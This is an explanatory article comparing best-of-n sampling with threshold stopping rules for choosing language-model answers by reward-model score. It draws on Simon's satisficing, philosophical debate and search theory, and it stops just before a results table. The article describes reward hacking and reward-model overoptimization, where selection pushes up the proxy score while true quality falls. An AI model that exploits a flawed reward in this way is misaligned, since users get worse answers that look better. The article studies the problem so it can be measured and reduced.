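# Stopping rules and satisficing in best-of-n sampling and reward-model search

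## Drawing many answers and choosing one by score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second model scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In a post on Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), OpenAI calls this perhaps the simplest way to optimise a measurable stand-in for what one wants. In WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning.

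Instead of drawing a fixed number of answers, a system can look at answers one at a time and stop at the first whose score is high enough. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that meets a set standard without looking for the best. Stopping early usually saves computation. Whether it also gives better or worse answers depends on how reliable the score is near the top of its range.

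### The basic terms

The *base model* is the language model that generates the candidate answers. It generates each one independently, before any selection. If it is prompted a hundred times for a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers, it might write sixty that work and forty that fail on lists of even length.

A *reward model* is a second model that gives each answer a number. Developers usually build one from human comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They take a trained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and show people pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the scores so that the answer people preferred tends to score higher. If people mostly picked the median programs that work, working programs will mostly score higher. In the usual statistical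 model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Adding five points to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine where zero is. Such a shift doesn't affect a rule that picks the highest score, but it can affect a rule that keeps drawing answers until one reaches a score of 3.

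The *proxy score* is the number the reward model gives, say 2.1 for a working program that computes a median and 2.4 for a tidier one that does not work. *True quality* is whatever the developers want the score to track, such as whether a program passes its tests or a careful reader's considered judgement of an essay.

Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, so an answer's rank is often more useful. An answer's *score quantile*, written u, is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer that scores higher than 95% of them has u = 0.95.

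The *density ratio* of an answer is how many times more likely it is after selection than under the base model. If the base model writes a certain program once in fifty draws and the selection rule returns it once in five, its density ratio is 10. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the answers the rule returns. It measures, in units called nats, how far selection has moved the distribution. If a rule returns only answers from the top-scoring tenth and keeps their relative frequencies the same, each of those answers becomes ten times as likely, and the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3 nats. OpenAI treats KL divergence as the amount of optimisation a method has applied.

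### The rules

Three procedures recur throughout the subject.

- *The max rule* (best-of-n sampling). Draw n answers from the base model. Score them all. Return the one with the highest proxy score.
- *The threshold rule.* Fix a threshold. Draw one answer and score it. If the score reaches the threshold, return the answer and stop; if not, draw again.
- *The capped threshold rule.* Follow the threshold rule, but make at most n draws. If none of the n answers passes, apply a fallback chosen in advance.

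Under the max rule, a system can generate all n answers at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for a single answer. The threshold rule draws answers one at a time, and the number of draws depends on the *pass rate*, the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that would pass. On average, it needs two draws if half would pass and fifty if one in fifty would. If the pass rate is zero, the plain threshold rule never stops, which is why it needs the cap on draws.

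If no answer has met the standard when the system reaches the cap, it can return the best answer so far, as the max rule would have done on that prompt. It can also abstain, either by telling the user that it has no answer or by passing the case to a person, so that every answer it does return has met the standard. Or it can return any of the rejected answers, such as the last one. This ignores the score for that prompt, which may be sensible when nobody trusts the score to rank poor answers. Similar rules are already routine. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that many safety and quality controls on deployed language models estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable and then show it, refuse, regenerate or escalate.

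### Why a high score can mislead

Every proxy score contains some error. The errors may cancel when averaged over all the answers to a prompt, but best-of-n keeps only the answer with the highest score. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and overrated answers are overrepresented among the high scorers. With more candidates, there are more chances for a badly overrated answer to be chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them? (2025)* attributes the problem to the tail of the distribution, where errors can make the max rule return answers with high scores and poor task performance. The effect also occurs outside text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores as n grew.

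The usual checks on a reward model can easily miss this because they measure how often it ranks the better of two answers higher, over ordinary pairs. With n = 64, the max rule returns an answer from the top 1 per cent of scores nearly half of the time, so a reward model could be excellent on the other 99 per cent and still lead to bad selections.

Overrating by itself does not make more selection harmful, though. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points better than average, but an answer that scores six points above average is still a better bet. For quality to fall as the score rises, something else has to go wrong. The noise may include occasional very large errors, or the search may reach answers unlike any in the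 reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Selection that raises the proxy score while true quality falls is called *reward hacking*.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They faced an obvious obstacle: to see where true quality turns down one needs a great many human judgements, which are expensive. Their way round it was to let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the gold model always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons, held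 back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then selected answers by the proxy score and recorded what the gold model gave them. (They also trained language models by reinforcement learning against the same proxies, with a broadly similar outcome.)

As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that a simple curve fitted the gold score R under best-of-n sampling:

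R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain over the base model, α sets how quickly the gain rises at first, and β sets how quickly it erodes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so they predicted the later part of the curve before measuring it.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely improved on chance. A larger base model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. They argue that ordinary noise would have lowered the curve without bending it downwards,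 but they did not test this interpretation separately.

As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment measures only the gap between two reward models, because the gold score is itself a model's output. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxies also shared the gold model's GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may be more like its errors than like a human's.

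The fall also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found few declines under best-of-n sampling on answer pools from several fields, all of them in code generation. Developers therefore have to check each reward model for the rise and fall rather than assume it.

### A worked example with three answers

An example from Gans shows how the choices of rule and threshold interact. For one prompt, the base model can give only three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true probabilities of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score gives 60% weight to the probability of being acceptable and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to reward. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, with the third answer highest because it has so much of the irrelevant feature.

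On the base model's ordinary output, this score has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. Gans uses the example to show that when fine-tuning pushes hard on such a score, the model ends up giving the third answer almost always, and acceptability drops from the base model's average of 0.743 towards 0.4. The results below, for selection among draws, are calculated directly from his figures and do not appear in his paper.

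| Rule | Draws on average | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| First answer drawn | 1 | 0.743 |
| Max rule, n = 4 | 4 | 0.844 |
| Max rule, n = 16 | 16 | 0.762 |
| Max rule, n = 64 | 64 | 0.537 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.880 |
| Threshold 0.60, at most 4 draws, then the best so far | 1.8 | 0.864 |
| Threshold 0.63 | 50 | 0.400 |

Under the max rule, the second answer wins only if every draw produces it, and the third wins if it appears even once. The first few draws mainly reduce the chance that the mediocre second answer wins. At n = 4 that chance is below 6 per cent, and the rule's acceptability peaks. After that, extra draws mainly give the bad third answer more chances to appear. From n = 19 onwards the max rule does worse than taking the first draw, and at n = 64 the third answer wins 73 per cent of the time.

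A threshold of 0.60 accepts the first answer and the third. The first is far more common, so it is usually drawn before the third and the rule stops there. The rule returns the third answer in only 4 per cent of cases. The max rule keeps drawing after it has found the good answer and sometimes replaces it with a worse one, so the threshold rule beats the max rule at its best n with half the draws.

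Raising the threshold to 0.63, however, removes the advantage. Only the third answer now passes, so the rule rejects good answers and always returns the worst one, after fifty draws on average. That is worse than the max rule at any n. Capping the search at 64 draws, with the highest-scoring answer so far as the fallback, helps a little. The rule then returns exactly what the max rule returns at n = 64, but takes 36 draws on average. The 0.03 change in threshold affects the result more than any switch between the two rules in the table, so the choice of threshold matters at least as much as the decision to use one.

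The example is artificial, and the direction of its result reverses if the rare third answer is excellent, with an acceptability of 1, while the probabilities and scores stay the same. The max rule at n = 64 then reaches 0.973, the threshold of 0.60 reaches 0.904, and the threshold of 0.63 reaches 1. The developer sees the same three scores at the same frequencies in both versions, so someone has to check whether answers from the very top of the score range are good to tell which version applies.

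## Simon's theory of satisficing

The threshold rule comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to economists' usual assumption that a person making a choice knows every option, can predict what each will lead to, ranks all the outcomes on one scale and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people do these calculations, or can do them, when a choice is at all complex. He wanted an account of sensible choice for someone with limited knowledge and limited power to compute, and he thought it might also suggest how to design and use computers.

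### Good enough or not good enough

The paper's main simplification is to score every payoff as either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable). Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any offer of at least that much counts as 1 and any lower offer counts as 0. The seller considers offers as they arrive and takes the first that counts as 1. Simon calls the cut-off an *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology.

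Simon gave two reasons for treating offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory when both meet the seller's threshold. First, sellers often have to accept or refuse one offer before they see the next, so they may never get to choose between the two. (If several offers arrive together, his seller takes the highest.) Second, if additional money matters less and less to the seller, a payoff with only two values may be close enough to the true one.

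Chess shows how much work satisficing can save. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Finding the best move would in principle require comparing them all, but a player who wants a good move can stop at the first one that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does. Simon tried this on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The method works only if the player can recognise a fair share of the winning positions as winning.

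Satisficing can also remove the need for probabilities, as Byron (2004) illustrates with a racetrack example in the introduction to the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*. A maximiser choosing between two $10 bets and no bet has to weigh each possible result by its probability. A satisficer can instead look for an option whose every possible result is good enough. If keeping the $10 is good enough, then not betting qualifies, whatever the horses' chances. This version of satisficing is extremely cautious, since it rules out any gamble with even one unsatisfactory possible result.

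In a companion paper of 1956, which used the word "satisfice", Simon asked in what environments such a simple rule is enough. He imagined an animal that needs only food, sees only a few steps ahead and wanders at random until food comes into view. Its survival depends on how thickly the food is spread and how long it can go without eating. Suppose, for illustration, that each move has a one in ten chance of bringing food into view. The chance of finding none in a hundred moves is about 1 in 38,000. If the chance per move is one in a thousand, the chance of finding none rises to 90 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the capped threshold rule. With a cap of 100 draws, the rule almost always finds a passing answer if the pass rate is 0.1, but usually fails if the pass rate is 0.001.

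### A standard that moves

A fixed standard creates a problem when no option meets it. Simon proposed what he called a vague principle, that the standard, or aspiration level, rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle to find any. Fewer options pass as the level rises, but at least one will pass if it falls far enough.

A chooser who finds no satisfactory option can either lower the standard or widen the search, and in Simon's account persistent choosers rely more on widening the search. He noticed this when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were reluctant to stay within the given options and tried to invent safer ones.

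Simon also worked out, in an appendix, how an ideally rational person would sell a house. Each day, the seller should accept only an offer at least as high as the amount he could expect to get by waiting. This threshold is an early form of the reservation value in the theory of search costs. Calculating it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers don't know. Simon expected them to start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until they receive one they accept.

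A system that samples answers from a language model could do the same, starting with a high threshold and lowering it after a run of rejections, which suggests that the pass rate for the prompt is low. But the system might then accept a tenth answer that it would have rejected as the first.

### Several standards at once

People often care about things that are hard to compare. Someone choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A maximiser has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon's chooser instead sets a separate standard for each and accepts a job that meets all of them. The same method applies to group decisions, where each member has a standard, and to decisions under uncertainty, where each possible consequence has to be acceptable.

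Researchers have since fitted such rules to records of what people looked at and chose, as in *A Satisficing Choice Model*. The rules need no exchange rate between criteria, but they can reject good options. A job that falls slightly short on climate fails, however good the salary. Adding standards also lowers the pass rate quickly. If half of all jobs meet each of four unrelated standards, only one job in sixteen meets all four. The same problem arises for language models whose answers must meet several standards, such as accuracy and safety.

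### What the rule is for

People use the word "satisficing" for different things. Richardson (2009), in *Satisficing*, takes it to be either a correct but banal insight, that people cannot optimise when they have to trade off values with no common measure, or a specific decision strategy. Even the strategy can serve different purposes, and a fairy-tale case from Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, helps to separate them. A woman who is granted one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably for the rest of her life. The wish-granter asks if she is sure she wouldn't like more, and she says yes. More money would make her better off, she would lose nothing by asking for it, and she knows of no hidden danger in asking. The question is whether her choice is rational.

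On one view, satisficing is an approximation to maximising. People would like the best option but use a simple rule because finding the best takes too much work. This fits most of what Simon wrote in 1955. He described searching for a plan that meets a minimum payoff as a sufficient approach to optimisation for practical purposes, provided that the chooser sets the minimum reasonably. On this view, satisficing gives the woman with the wish no reason to choose the lesser option, because she already knows which option is better and the rule would save her no work. Simon seems to have agreed about such cases. Slote quotes a later article in which Simon wrote that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives will choose "the best of those known to be available".

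Her choice is also a mistake if satisficing means maximising once the cost of search is counted. On this view, a chooser stops when the expected gain from looking further is smaller than the cost of looking, and for her the cost is zero. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that this is a subtle kind of optimising. Satisficing and this kind of optimising may stop at the same point, but they need different information. A satisficer only has to know whether the current option is good enough, whereas the optimiser has to know how likely a better option is, how much better it would be and what the search would cost. Simon wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if gains and search costs could be measured in the same units, but he thought that choosers generally do not know these costs.

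Estimating the costs may also take more effort than it is worth. In Schmidtz's example, a shopper could search for the best toothpaste, or for the exact point at which further searching stops being worthwhile, but finding that point requires a search of its own. Eventually the shopper has to settle for something that seems good enough. This is a good argument for using a simple rule while options remain unknown, but it doesn't justify declining an option known to be better.

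Slote thinks a moderate person can rationally choose a comfortable life and have no interest in more, even while admitting that more would make her better off. She isn't trying to approximate a maximum or save effort. He contrasts her with an ascetic, who tries to keep his satisfactions to a minimum, whereas she wants to be well off up to a point.

### The dispute about declining something better

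Schmidtz rejects this use of satisficing, and Slote reports a similar objection from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

1. A choice is rational only if the chooser does not see clearly better reasons for an option that she turns down.
2. Being good enough gives her no reason to prefer the smaller sum, because the larger sum is good enough too.
3. Whatever makes the larger sum better for her is a reason to choose it.
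4. She therefore sees better reasons for the larger sum, and her choice is irrational.

Slote replies that people do not always need a reason to choose one option over another. Someone facing two equally convenient staircases can take either, and would be stuck if rationality required a reason for preferring one. Schmidtz accepts that it can be sensible to leave some choices to impulse, as when a commuter who is late for a train grabs the nearest blouse. The wish is unlike either case. The staircases are equally good and the commuter is saving time, but the woman is comparing two sums, knows which would leave her better off, and has all the time she wants.

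Slote has a better reply. He says she does have a reason to prefer the smaller sum, because the larger one is much more than she needs, and to a moderate person that counts against it. In his supporting example, many people given the choice of one or two free copies of the morning paper would take one, even if a second would be no trouble to carry and nobody else wanted it. Having no use for the second copy seems reason enough to decline it.

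A critic can accept the newspaper case and still say that lack of need only breaks ties. Two copies leave the reader no better off than one, whereas more money would leave the woman better off. Slote finds it implausible that lack of need, if it counts as a reason at all, should be outweighed by every gain in well-being, however small. He may be right, but the newspaper case can't establish this, because a second copy brings the reader no gain to weigh against the lack of need.

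Another objection is that if the moderate option has some special value, choosing it is a form of maximising. *We Are Optimizers* raises this objection against defences of satisficing when all the options are in view, and treats cases of search as more plausible. Slote answers with the example of self-sacrifice. A person who dies to save others may be doing what he most wants, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is pursuing his own greatest good. Likewise, the woman may satisfy her strongest preference without choosing what is best for her.

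This answer rebuts the claim that she must secretly be seeking her own greatest advantage, but it doesn't show that she knowingly does something she has less reason to do. Slote says that a moderate person can regard asking for less as the best thing to do, even though the result is not the best for her. Schmidtz agrees that someone may want moderation for its own sake and choose the more moderate of two options for that reason. But he denies that "it is good enough" can justify taking the worse option when the better one is also good enough.

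Schmidtz and Slote agree about some house sales. Schmidtz says that if offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together and the seller prefers the larger, calling the smaller one satisfactory does not justify taking it. Slote considers firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 and sees nothing to stop a moderate seller from taking the $90,000. Accepting money that has already been offered isn't grubbing, though striving for more might be, and the seller may one day need the extra money. They disagree about a seller who has one satisfactory offer and could safely wait a few days for a higher one. Slote thinks the seller may reasonably accept at once. Schmidtz suspects that this only sounds reasonable because turning down a good offer is risky in any real housing market, and readers can't put that risk out of their minds even though the example excludes it.

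Satisficing is easier to defend when there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows a case about an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day to drink it is always worthwhile. He still does better to pick some day, such as New Year's Eve, than to wait forever. Best-of-n sampling would pose a mild version of the same problem if draws took no time or compute and the score were perfectly accurate. One more draw could never make the result worse and might improve it, so no value of n would be best.

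### Testing whether people satisfice

It is hard to tell from a final choice alone whether someone who missed the best option stopped looking too soon or looked at everything and misjudged the options. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) addressed this problem by recording people's provisional choices as well as their final ones.

In their experiment, students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words. Each sum had either three or seven additions and subtractions and was worth its answer in dollars. Students started with a $0 option selected and could change their selection at any time for up to two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment from those two minutes, and the option selected at that moment counted as the student's choice. Since nobody knew the moment in advance, the best strategy was to keep the best sum found so far selected at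 all times. The sequence of selections therefore shows roughly what each student had found and when. The researchers collected 1,066 rounds from 76 students.

When students changed their selection, they nearly always moved to a more valuable sum, which suggests that they worked out one sum at a time and compared it with the best so far. For 68 of the 76 students, this pattern was clearly stronger than random switching would produce. For these 68, Caplin and colleagues estimated a single threshold value for each combination of list length and sum length. They then checked how often students kept searching when their best sum was below the threshold and stopped when it was above. About 86 per cent of decisions fitted this rule for the short sums and about 78 per cent for the long ones, compared with 50 per cent if students had stopped at random. These percentages slightly overstate the fit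 because the researchers estimated the thresholds from the same decisions.

The table gives the estimated levels and the average number of sums in a list that would exceed each level. The averages are not in the paper but follow from the distribution the researchers used to generate the values.

| Sums in the list | Level, short sums | Number above it | Level, long sums | Number above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
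| 10 | $9.54 | 0.9 | $6.36 | 2.0 |
| 20 | $11.18 | 1.2 | $9.95 | 1.7 |
| 40 | $15.54 | 0.8 | $10.84 | 2.7 |

Students stopped searching at a lower value when the sums were longer, which makes sense because each sum took more effort to check. They stopped at a higher value when the lists were longer, which is harder to explain because the number of options doesn't affect the stopping value in Caplin and colleagues' model of optimal search. In that model, the value depends on the effort of checking another option and the distribution of values. The students behaved more as if they were holding out for roughly the best sum in the list when the sums were short, and for one of the best two or three when the sums were long. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may bring a habit from everyday life, where looking through a larger set also teaches them what is available.

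Under the payment scheme, a new selection became less likely to affect the student's pay as a round went on, so an ideal searcher would have lowered the level over time. The students showed no sign of doing this. A rule with a falling level conflicted with 32 per cent of the comparisons that could test it, and a rule with a fixed level conflicted with 24 per cent. This favours Simon's view that people use a serviceable rule of thumb over the view that they work out the value of continued search.

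Two other explanations fit the results less well. If students had searched for a set time, those who found a valuable sum early would have kept searching, but they stopped early. Simulations suggest that if students had examined every sum and made mistakes in the arithmetic, they would have missed the best option in 44 per cent of rounds with 40 long sums, but they missed it in 81 per cent.

Satisficing describes some human searches well, but evidence from other settings is less favourable. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing Behavior*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest found that online shoppers' decisions to continue searching did not depend on the prices they had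 already seen. A model in which people decide beforehand how many shops to visit fitted the data better. This is close to the max rule, with shops in place of answers.

### When the test itself is wrong

Simon's chooser lacks time and does not know what other options exist, but can tell a satisfactory option from an unsatisfactory one. In the chess example, Simon requires only that the player distinguish reasonably well between won, drawn and lost positions. If a promising move is bad, the player discovers this by looking further ahead and rejects the move before playing it. The dollar values determine which option is better in the experiment with sums, while the author stipulates it in the philosophical examples.

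A reward model gives no such assurance. Suppose a system has already drawn two answers that pass the threshold, and one scores higher. There is no further search to avoid, and few users would want a less accurate answer for the sake of moderation, so the system should return the higher-scoring answer if the score is sound. But in the earlier example with three possible answers, the higher-scoring of the two that passed a threshold of 0.60 was much worse. Stopping early would have been right there even if draws had taken no compute or time, so Simon's reason for stopping, to save search effort, does not explain why it was right.

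Scoring error justifies stopping early only if further search would tend to replace good answers with worse ones that score higher. The earlier case of normally distributed noise shows that error alone isn't enough. The threshold rule is also vulnerable to error, because the first answer to pass may have passed by mistake.

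## Search costs and the best place to stop

Unlike Simon's house seller, a system that samples answers from a language model can draw hundreds of answers to a prompt and record their scores. If it knows the distribution of scores and the cost of a draw, it can calculate a threshold for stopping that does at least as well on average as any other stopping rule. Stopping at the first answer that meets this threshold is the kind of satisficing that Schmidtz considers a subtle form of optimising.

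### The reservation value

Suppose that each draw costs c, in the same units as the score, and that the aim is to maximise the score of the returned answer minus the total cost of drawing. Let z be the best score so far. The next answer, with score v, improves on z by v − z if it is better and by nothing if it is worse, because the system still has the earlier answer. The average improvement, E[(v − z)₊], shrinks as z rises. At one particular score it equals the cost of the draw:

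E[(v − τ)₊] = c

This score, τ, is the *reservation value*, and the best rule is to stop at the first answer that scores τ or more. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) call it the fair-cap value in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. They take the rule from the economist Martin Weitzman's solution to the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. Weitzman's boxes can differ in cost and in the odds of each prize, but repeated draws from one model on one prompt are like an endless supply of boxes with the same cost and odds.

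The rule needs to consider only the next draw. If the best score so far is below τ, one more draw gains more on average than it costs, even if the system stops right afterwards, so the system should draw again. If the best score is at or above τ, the next draw gains no more on average than it costs. The same is true of every later draw because the best score never falls, so no plan for further drawing can have an expected gain greater than its expected cost.

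The threshold therefore stays the same however long the search has lasted. The system can't recover the resources it has already used, and independent draws from a known distribution give no information about the next one. The system also never goes back to an earlier answer. All the earlier answers scored below τ, so the first to pass is the best so far.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) shows that the average net payoff of this rule is exactly τ. If q is the pass rate, the rule makes 1/q draws on average, at a cost of c/q. By the definition of τ, passing answers exceed the threshold by c/q on average, so subtracting the search cost leaves τ. A developer should therefore be indifferent between running the search and receiving an answer that scores τ without searching.

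### An example with exponential scores

Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the share of answers scoring above x is e^(−x). About 37 per cent score above 1, for example. Let each draw cost 0.01. For this distribution, E[(v − τ)₊] is e^(−τ), and setting this equal to the cost of a draw gives a threshold τ of ln 100, or about 4.61. One answer in a hundred passes, so the rule makes 100 draws on average, at an average total cost of 1. The answer it returns has an average score of 5.61, or 4.61 after subtracting the average search cost.

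Under the max rule, the average highest score among n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The nth draw adds 1/n to this average, which covers the draw's cost of 0.01 up to n = 100. The best of 100 answers scores 5.19 on average, and subtracting the total cost of 1 leaves a net payoff of 4.19.

| Rule | Draws on average | Average score | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule, n = 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 4.19 |
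| Threshold 3 | 20 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Threshold 4 | 55 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Threshold 4.61 | 100 | 5.61 | 4.61 |
| Threshold 5 | 148 | 6.00 | 4.52 |
| Threshold 6 | 403 | 7.00 | 2.97 |
| Threshold 4.61, at most 100 draws, then the best so far | 63 | 5.02 | 4.39 |

The best threshold and the best fixed n use the same average number of draws, but the threshold rule distributes them better. Half of the time it stops within 69 draws, and one time in twenty it needs about 300 or more. The max rule always makes 100 draws, even if an early answer is excellent or all 100 are poor. A lower threshold could match the max rule's average score of 5.19 with about 66 draws on average, 34 per cent fewer.

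The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right, since anything between about 3.6 and 5.3 beats the best fixed n. But setting it too high is worse than setting it too low, because the number of draws grows exponentially with the threshold. A threshold of 6 loses twice as much as a threshold of 3, although it is closer to the correct value.

### Caps, lost answers and unknown distributions

A cap on the number of draws leaves the threshold unchanged, as long as the system keeps its earlier answers. One more draw is still worth its cost whenever the best score so far is below τ and the cap allows it. At the cap, the system may have to go back to an answer it passed over. With a cap of 100 in the example, this happens 37 per cent of the time. The cap lowers the net payoff from 4.61 to 4.39, which is still higher than the max rule's payoff.

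The threshold does change if rejected options disappear, as they do for a seller whose buyers won't wait. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2026), in *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities*, set out the standard solution for a fixed number of free draws. As in Simon's house sale, each threshold is the average payoff from carrying on. The chooser must accept the last draw, so the thresholds are calculated backwards from there. With five exponential draws of mean 1, the first four thresholds are 1.82, 1.62, 1.37 and 1.00. The average payoff is 1.98, compared with 2.28 for someone who can see all five draws and then choose the best. As the number of draws grows, a single fixed threshold can still guarantee about 63 per cent of the average maximum for any continuous distribution of non-negative values.

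If a system stores its answers and the distribution is known, lowering the threshold as the cap approaches only makes the system stop too soon.

The better reason to lower a threshold is that the system didn't know the distribution at the start, and low scores have changed its estimate. Suppose the system first assumes an average score of 1, then finds that the average is nearer 0.5. With exponential scores and the same search cost, the reservation value drops from 4.61 to 1.96. An early answer that scored 2.5 was below the old threshold but is above the new one, so the system should now return it.

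### Putting a price on a draw

The calculation requires a cost in units of score, and those units differ between reward models. Jacobson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores among answers to the same prompt was typically between 0.6 and 1 for two reward models, and between 0.005 and 0.01 for a third. A cost of 0.01 per draw is therefore trivial for the first two models but prohibitive for the third.

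Adding a constant to every score, however, doesn't change which answer the system stops at, because the reservation value rises by the same constant. The rule therefore works even though human comparisons don't fix where zero is, but it also means that the reservation value is not an absolute standard of quality. If every answer to a prompt is poor, the reservation value is low and the rule returns a poor answer after a short search. A developer who wants the system to withhold such answers needs another kind of threshold, such as one learned from human rejections.

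A point of proxy score may also be worth less than a point of true quality. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brought only half a point of quality on average. If the same ratio held with exponential scores, a draw costing 0.01 in units of quality would need to raise the score by 0.02 on average to be worth making. The reservation value would then be 3.91, and the search would take 50 draws instead of 100. Scoring error can therefore halve the amount of search worth doing even when higher scores still mean higher quality on average.

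### Learning the threshold during the search

Kalayci and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates the reservation value as the answers arrive. To make costs comparable across prompts, it converts each score to an *acceptance rate*. Answers that score at or above a benchmark, the 99th percentile of the base model's scores on that prompt, have a rate of 1. The rate for a lower-scoring answer is twice the probability that a person would prefer it to a benchmark answer, according to the usual model of human comparisons. An answer one point below the benchmark has a rate of 0.54, and one two points below has a rate of 0.24. The developer can then state the cost of a draw as a fraction of the value of an accepted answer.

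The algorithm repeats the following steps after a minimum number of draws:

1. Take the exponential of every score so far and keep the values above the median.
2. Fit an exponential curve to these values, as an estimate of the upper tail of the distribution.
3. Calculate a high and a low estimate of how far the tail extends.
4. Use the low estimate to place the benchmark and the high estimate to predict what further draws might bring. Together these give an upper confidence bound on the reservation value.
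5. Stop if the acceptance rate of the best answer so far reaches that bound, and return that answer. Otherwise, draw again.

The upper bound makes the system search a little too long while its estimates are uncertain, but the bound moves closer to the true value as scores accumulate. Stopping too early would be harder to correct, because the system would not collect the scores needed to reveal the error.

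Kalayci and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss from this learning for a simpler version of the algorithm, with exponentially distributed scores. Compared with Weitzman's rule, the algorithm loses at most about the mean score, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This limit is too loose to show that the algorithm beats best-of-n, so the case for it depends on experiments. In the example above, the mean score was 1 and Weitzman's rule beat the best fixed n by only 0.42, so a loss within the limit could wipe out the advantage.

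The researchers took 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated 960 answers to each prompt, and two reward models scored them. This gave 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model. For each combination, the researchers shuffled the answers into 100 random orders and ran the stopping rules on each order.

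In one test, both methods averaged the same number of draws on each prompt. In most cost settings, the adaptive algorithm found the higher score in more than 54 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Even a threshold rule that knew the exact distribution would win only about 61 per cent on this measure when n is large. In another test, the algorithm matched or beat the net payoff of the best fixed n in nearly all cases, without anyone having to find that n beforehand.

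For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the algorithm needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer draws than best-of-n to reach the same average acceptance rate, and the saving grew as the target rose. This main result came from a variant with no cost per draw, in which the developer chooses the target and the system stops once its best answer appears to reach it. This approach is closer to Simon's aspiration level than to Weitzman's rule, although the standard is relative to what the base model can do on the prompt.

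The acceptance rate is a formula applied to the proxy score; no person accepted or rejected any of these answers. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm finds high-scoring answers with less compute, but not whether the answers are better.

### BEACON and a check against correct answers

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It assumes that a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The method starts with three draws and updates its estimates after each further one. It stores only the best score, the estimated mean and spread, and the number of draws so far. It uses these to look up the value of continuing in a precomputed table, and stops when that value falls below the cost. The table takes into account the cap on draws, which was 32 in the main experiments. The update treats improbably low scores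 as average, so that one very bad answer doesn't distort the estimates.

BEACON draws more samples when scores vary widely and fewer when they are close together. Harder prompts therefore don't always get more samples. If the answers are uniformly bad, BEACON stops early, because the similar scores suggest that another sample is unlikely to be better.

Wan and colleagues measured true quality on 120 competition maths problems by checking the final answers. They also used AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges answers to general instructions against GPT-4's. The table shows their results with the larger of two reward models.

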